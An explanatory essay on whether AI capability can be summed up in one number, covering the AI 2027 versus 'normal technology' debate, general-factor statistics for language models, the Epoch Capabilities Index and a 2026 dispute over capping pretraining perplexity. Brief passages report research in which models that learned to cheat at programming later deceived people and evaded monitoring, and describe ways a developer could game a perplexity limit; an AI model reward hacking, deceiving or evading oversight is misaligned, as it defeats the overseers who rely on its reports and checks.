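In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with their opponents, in Asterisk magazine. *AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon surpasses people at everything. Three of its authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, signed the statement.

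The two sides of the debate over "AI as Normal Technology" avoided arguing about superintelligence by agreeing on a definition of "strong AGI". Strong AGI can learn, adapt to new situations, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and it does virtually everything people do, only faster and more cheaply. Because it at least matches the best humans on nearly every ability, nobody had to combine the abilities into a single score. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that it would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within the next decade.

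| | Both sides | Narayanan and Kapoor | *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | Probably not before 2029 | Needs slow feedback from the real world | More likely than not within a decade |
| Benchmarks | AI will probably master most existing ones soon | Weak evidence that AI can replace workers | Some are important evidence about automating AI research |
| Alignment | Unsolved, and not safe as the only defense | Helpful alongside other controls | Essential for strong AGI, because other controls will fail |
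| Self-improving AI | Dangerous if it happens in secret | Outside bottlenecks will limit it | Could cause an intelligence explosion |

They also agreed that AI must not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, that developers should have to undergo independent audits, and that governments need more technical expertise. These points don't depend on whether intelligence falls on a single scale. They disagree about whether a laboratory by itself can produce strong AGI and whether people could stay in control once it exists.

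Later events have contradicted some of what they agreed on. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's results of October 2026 proved that wrong, at least for mathematics. They also said that AI wouldn't be able to work alone for long periods before strong AGI. In May 2026, after Google reported that its agents had built an operating system for $916, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticized Google for withholding the evidence. But they accepted that agents could now work for very long periods on certain tasks without getting stuck.

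Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030 when he signed. A year later, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported that Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. His opponent, Ege Erdil, put it at about 20%, and they agreed that even a 20% chance was high enough to make a plan necessary.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2026

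In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan defended the framework. He called it correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He and Kapoor had already admitted that self-improving AI would make it more likely that they were wrong.

Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research makes this exception important. A doubling of the rate of progress isn't a discontinuity, and Anthropic still employs researchers, so the framework hasn't failed by Narayanan's test. He also warned that "self-improvement" could mean anything from automatically adjusting a model's settings to replacing the creativity of every AI researcher in the world. It is hard to know when the exception would apply without a stated point between those extremes.

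His best new evidence concerned reliability. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might do the same 70% of tasks perfectly every time, or it might fail unpredictably at any task. A company could safely use the first agent but not the second, yet the tests his team examined gave both the same score. Over about two years, the accuracy of leading models rose sharply, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

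Narayanan's view of creativity has held up less well. He said that AI seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, though he allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Within weeks, as *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* recounts, a model had obtained new results on ten well-known problems, using about $2,000 of computation. Mathematics fits his claim that AI does best where a computer can check the answer, but these results are more than a few narrow exceptions. In August he and Kapoor published another essay, listed in *At a glance*. According to its title, AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

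He also said people would have to fight for control. People using AI are in a race with AI acting alone, he said, and winning it will take policy, politics and hard work. He thinks a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be a catastrophe for democracy even if the AI were perfectly aligned. The 2025 essay had predicted that people would stay in control mainly because of market forces, with regulation in support. The new emphasis is easier to defend, but it depends partly on people carrying out a plan, which they may fail to do.

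Much the same is true of misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands, because AI requires no scarce material like enriched uranium and rivals can match the best models within months. They prefer resilience, meaning many separate defenses across society, but admit that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for it.

### How critics have answered the new terms

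Some critics also apply the scalar critique to the replacements for "superintelligence". In Seoul, Narayanan listed self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate dimensions of progress, none of which implies another. He compared them to the islands of Hawaii, which explorers can call by one name from far away but need to name separately as they get close. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), also doubts that AGI is well defined and describes a continuum with no single point of arrival. But he readily accepts that AI will be very powerful, so for him the doubt about the word does not make AI any less dangerous.

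The linguist Emily Bender applies the objection to the term "AI" itself. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that programs for predicting protein shapes, playing chess and producing text have little in common, and that the name has been a marketing term since John McCarthy and his colleagues used it to raise money in the 1950s. This is a reason not to treat progress in one kind of program as progress in all of them, but it is a much weaker objection to testing whether a particular model helps people plan a biological weapon.

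Other critics ask how AI would gain power rather than dispute the definitions. The Ezra Klein Show called its October 2026 interview with Narayanan *Intelligence Isn't Power*. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi complain in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that forecasters treat AGI as a magic solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. This criticism applies more to Karnofsky's PASTA than to Carlsmith, who lists many of the institutions and physical obstacles that would hinder an AI.

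Lee Vinsel, who writes about technology and society, finds in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people are taking up generative AI in an entirely ordinary way. The journalist Derek Thompson's position shows why that may not settle whether AI is normal, the question he asks in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he accepts their account of jobs and growth but thinks the risks from cyberattacks and biology are abnormal enough to justify restricting what companies release. In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the blogger theahura thinks the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will come to do everything people can. That may be true of jobs, but an AI with the right few abilities could be dangerous well before it can do everything.

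In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements ruled it out. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to settle the odds. They also distrust any probability for AI catastrophe because there are no similar past events to count. The enormous disagreement among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report supports this distrust.

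Alexander and his co-authors reply that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and another quarter put it above 40%. In early March 2020, people could also have called a global COVID-19 pandemic speculative. Not knowing the size of a risk is a poor reason to act as if it were zero, though it does make it harder to decide how much to give up to avoid the risk.

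The most hostile critics think the vocabulary serves somebody's interests. In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan argues that prophecies of superintelligence strengthen the companies building AI and distract from the harm their products already do. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, nearly calls the newer warnings a retreat that keeps the old conclusion, and remarks that industry leaders still frame them in familiar terms. Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, also rejects the alternative, and titled her November 2026 talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

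The suspicion about motives is reasonable, because Anthropic announced its accelerating research in a document for investors. But a company's motive for repeating a claim doesn't make the claim false, and a company that wanted to avoid restrictions might find the "normal technology" view just as useful.

People who restate the danger can answer the charge of retreat by pointing out that revising a premise under criticism is a normal part of arguing. Narayanan and Kapoor did something similar when they replaced "intelligence" with "power". Some of the supposed replacements are also older than the criticism. Bostrom defined decisive strategic advantage in 2014 and Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016, both before Kelly's essay appeared in 2017. The charge is fair only when someone adopts a weaker premise but keeps a conclusion that needed the stronger one. For example, someone might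 show that AI will transform the economy and then conclude, without further argument, that it will take control.

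## Whether one number can describe AI ability after all

Several of these restatements assume that the abilities that matter develop together. Karnofsky's copies have to be competent at everything a remote worker does, and an AI that excels at hacking needs at least passable judgment to turn stolen money into power. If a model that is good at one thing is usually good at the rest, a single score describes most of the differences between models, and the scalar critique matters less in practice than in principle. Psychologists have been testing since 1904 whether people's abilities go together in this way.

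### Spearman's general factor

That year the English psychologist Charles Spearman published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. In one of his samples, he compared how boys at a preparatory school did in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling musical pitches apart. Every pair of measures was positively correlated, even French and pitch. The correlations ranged from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for pitch and music, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

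Spearman explained this by supposing that each score reflects a *general factor*, which all the tests share, plus an ability specific to that test. If aᵢ is the correlation between test i and the general factor, then two tests i and j should correlate at

rᵢⱼ = aᵢ × aⱼ

so tests with values of 0.9 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.54. Later statisticians developed principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. For Spearman's six measures, this first component captures about 68%. In modern sets of mental tests, a general factor usually accounts for something like 40–50%.

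The percentage mostly restates the correlations. If n tests have an average correlation of r, the first component must capture at least (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the variation, which is 55% for ten tests with an average correlation of 0.5. The percentage also doesn't show why the tests correlate. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern would also appear if the mind had a huge number of small, unrelated abilities and every test drew on many of them, since any two tests would share some.

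A general factor also describes how the members of one population differ from each other. We can't use a factor found in schoolboys to rank a boy against an octopus, so it doesn't answer Kelly's objection. It doesn't provide the evidence Michell demands that intelligence is a quantity, either.

### The same statistics for language models

Researchers have tested many language models, which makes them easy to study in this way. David Ilić (2023) analyzed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard that then used four tests, along with 88 from an older one, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that ability was not a single thing. Three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling, fitted their results better.

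*Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, allows for both findings. Its first component is general ability, and the next two emphasize reasoning and programming. Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) likewise found a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge and reading.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 | 4 | 85% by one factor |
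| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Most of it, by three factors |
| Ruan and colleagues | About 80 | 8 | Nearly 80% by one component, about 97% by three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A strong general factor and a narrower one |

These percentages are much higher than those for people, but the range of models can explain this. The largest were trained with thousands of times as much computation as the smallest, and more computation improves scores on almost every test. A psychologist who gave the same tests to toddlers, teenagers and adults would also find an enormous general factor, mostly because of age. In addition, many models on public leaderboards are slightly altered copies of a few originals, so the 1,232 models amount to far fewer independent cases.

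In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a strong general component in Epoch's data, which he said could mean either that skills carry over from one test to another or that developers are working on all the tests at once. If the second explanation is right, an ability that nobody trains for could lag far behind. A second component separated Anthropic's Claude models from the others, because they were better at working as agents and worse at vision and mathematics.

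The general component is still useful for prediction. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting how well models would do as agents, some of which used the first component as an intermediate step. They tested the methods on 38 models, but for their actual forecasts they preferred a different single number, a rating based on people's votes for the better of two answers.

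### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most widely used single score is now the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It borrows a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the method places models and tests on the same scale, so a model can get a score without taking every test. In the underlying formula, a model's expected result on a test is

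p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI's index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, covers more than 200 models and dozens of tests. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Anthropic used its own version of the index, covering about 300 models and hundreds of tests, to judge whether its research had sped up. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organization, most of those tests are internal, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

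The index has no equivalent of Ilić's 85%, because its formula assumes that each model has only one capability. It would produce a score for each model even if abilities were unrelated, although the scores would then predict individual results badly. Two models with the same score should do about equally well on every test, and researchers can check whether they do.

### Equal scores, different abilities

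OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came out within about two weeks of each other in July 2026, with almost the same index score (161.1 for Sol and 161.6 for Opus 5). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a later model, lists results for both. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar environments, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol 7.8%. On SRE-Bench, which requires reconstructing how a program works without its source code, Sol scored 55.9% and Opus 5 12.5%. Neither model was better on both tests, and a reader could not infer these differences from index scores half a point apart.

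GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 37.1% on the genetics test GeneBench Pro. These scores don't prove that Astra's abilities are uneven, because 41% on a very hard test can be more impressive than 98% on an easier one. Better evidence is that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by almost ten points on FrontierMath but trailed it by almost eight on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge.

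Even one model's result on one test can depend on the setup. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning, but 62.7% with the test's default software. Its overall rating varies too. OpenAI's launch table put Astra at 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis' intelligence index, while the firm's own page, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts it at 57.

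A strong general factor can exist alongside gaps like these, because the factor measures whether models rise together and not how high they are on each task. Here are invented scores for three generations of a model, on a scale where a skilled person gets 50 on everything:

| | Mathematics | Office projects | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| Generation 2 | 75 | 30 | 10 |
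| Generation 3 | 90 | 40 | 15 |
| Skilled person | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Every correlation between the columns is exactly 1, so one factor explains all of the variation between the generations. Yet the newest model is far better than people at mathematics and far worse at handling objects. At the same rate of progress, models would match people at office projects in generation 4 and at handling objects in generation 10. Abilities can therefore improve together but reach the human level at different times, as METR found with time horizons across domains.

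A single factor can explain most of the variation in test scores across all models but little of it among the best ones. Suppose that across all models, general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and the ability specific to each test has a standard deviation of 5. General ability then accounts for 10² / (10² + 5²), or 80%, of the variation in a test. Among the leading models, general ability might vary by only 2 points while the specific abilities vary as much as before. Its share then falls to 2² / (2² + 5²), about 14%. Epoch's scores range from 54 to more than 160, so one number easily separates an old model from a new one, but it is much less informative about the few models at the top, which are the ones that worry people.

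This gives some support to arguments that assume an AI will have several abilities at once, since a developer who builds an AI that is much better at programming will probably find that it is also better at mathematics and hacking. The support is weaker for persuasion, running an organization or keeping a plot secret, because the tests behind these studies hardly cover them. A strong general factor is also compatible with the "strange intelligence" that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect.

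### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed in an essay that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the two men suggested perplexity as the measure. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) adds that Altman and Brockman said OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which hurt its competitive position. The essay named no outside body to check compliance.

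*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always guessing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers also call log-perplexity the *pretraining loss*, because reducing it is the goal of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model.

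OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of text. If he is right, progress in prediction is the best guide to progress in everything else. He published OpenAI's scores for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on private code that the models hadn't seen in training.

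According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is standard, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where perplexity is about 2, but he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that companies commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

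METR analyzed the numbers two days after OpenAI published them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one. If the measure is sound, choosing a limit is therefore urgent.

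The shape of the curve may partly reflect how OpenAI took the measurements. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape is an artifact, and notes that OpenAI admits the set of test code is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The post expresses doubt that this explains the acceleration, but points out an oddity in the earlier data. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, even though they are almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher on Epoch's index.

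Perplexity is also a poor measure for limiting how far AI may exceed *human* ability. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues used prediction games to show that people are worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, AI overtook people years ago, when it could barely write a working program. A limit based on perplexity can restrict how far AI advances beyond earlier AI, but it can't show how far AI exceeds people.

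### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main one is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks such as programming. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, and 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

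| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses, but their scores on the index rise from 130 to 140.

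Companies could also adjust the measure without changing what a model can do. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 1/4. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 4. If it is two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, though the prediction is just as good. Researchers can correct for this by measuring perplexity per character instead of per token. But each company also tests its models on its own private code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only how steeply the curves fall.

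A company that wanted to stay under a limit could make its model worse at prediction in some way that hardly matters. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, yet it could be extremely capable. More subtly, a developer could train a model to give one correct token in every thousand a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. This would raise its log-perplexity by 100/1,000, or 0.1, enough for a model at 0.81 to score about the same as GPT-4.

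Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A model trained with rewards can learn to get them by cheating, and 极客慢生活 cites Anthropic research from 2025 in which models that learned to cheat at programming later deceived people and evaded monitoring. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also reports Kaplan's warning that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

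Researchers can partly measure how much a limit would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 models that anyone can download. After correcting for differences in tokenization, he predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its perplexity and release date. Together, these explained 90% of the variation in scores. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models' scores rose by 13.3 points a year overall. So about half the progress would have continued even if perplexity had stopped falling (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

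Ivanov warns that this may not apply to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit led those companies to work harder on everything else. His result supports Kaplan's claim that perplexity misses a great deal, but it also shows that perplexity captures about as much as it misses. Halving the speed of AI progress would be a large effect for a rule based on one number.

### A dispute between companies

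Pachocki hopes that perplexity could serve as "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". Kaplan answers with a form of the scalar critique, arguing that one number leaves out important abilities and can rank two models in the wrong order. Kelly made a similar argument to persuade people who feared AI that they had little to fear, whereas Kaplan makes it to a rival company that, like him, wants to slow AI down if it becomes too dangerous.

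Kaplan's version is much narrower than Kelly's, however. He uses Anthropic's index, itself a single number, to show that o3 is more capable than GPT-4o. He objects to relying on one measure that companies could evade, and wants to follow overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already published separate measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and where its computing power goes.

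Pachocki also qualified his position. He wrote of perplexity "and other measurements", and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, credit him with naming four difficulties himself. Companies' scores are hard to compare, they don't correspond to particular dangers, they miss progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. The two companies seem to disagree more about how much weight a rule should give the most convenient measurement of intelligence than about what intelligence is.

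### Why rules tend to need a threshold

Abilities can vary in many ways, but a rule about whether a company may start its next training run has to reduce everything known about a model to a yes or a no. A single threshold is the easiest way to do that. Rivals can also agree on one more easily, because each can see whether the others have kept to it.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes why an earlier single number, the computing power used in training, appealed to governments. When progress came mainly from larger training runs, regulators could track the chips and electricity those runs needed and roughly predict a new model's abilities before it was built. California's limit of 10²⁶ operations dates from that period. But computing power is a poor guide when companies learn to do more with less of it. For that reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted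 in Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks perplexity is a much better basis for a limit than computing power alone.

A rule can use a crude measure as long as the people it restricts can't easily evade it. The legal limit on blood alcohol is one example. One driver at the limit may be much drunker than another, but police can measure alcohol at the roadside and can't measure judgment. Using the limit doesn't imply that drunkenness has only one dimension. A driver can't get drunker without raising the reading. A limit based on perplexity would be easier to evade, because an AI company can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity.

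The alternative is to set several limits and stop when a model crosses any of them, as company policies on dangerous capabilities do. This avoids the objection to using a single number, but each added test raises the chance of a false alarm. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a safe model, the chance that at least one stops it is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Companies that lose months to false alarms will press for fewer tests or higher limits.

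Larsen and colleagues think a simple limit on perplexity would be good, though less so than other ways of slowing AI down, and would accept it as part of a larger scheme. They also think it is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it at least involves a definite number. Perplexity could be most useful as an early warning, because a developer can measure it during pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. A sudden fall would be a reason to test the model for specific abilities before training it further.
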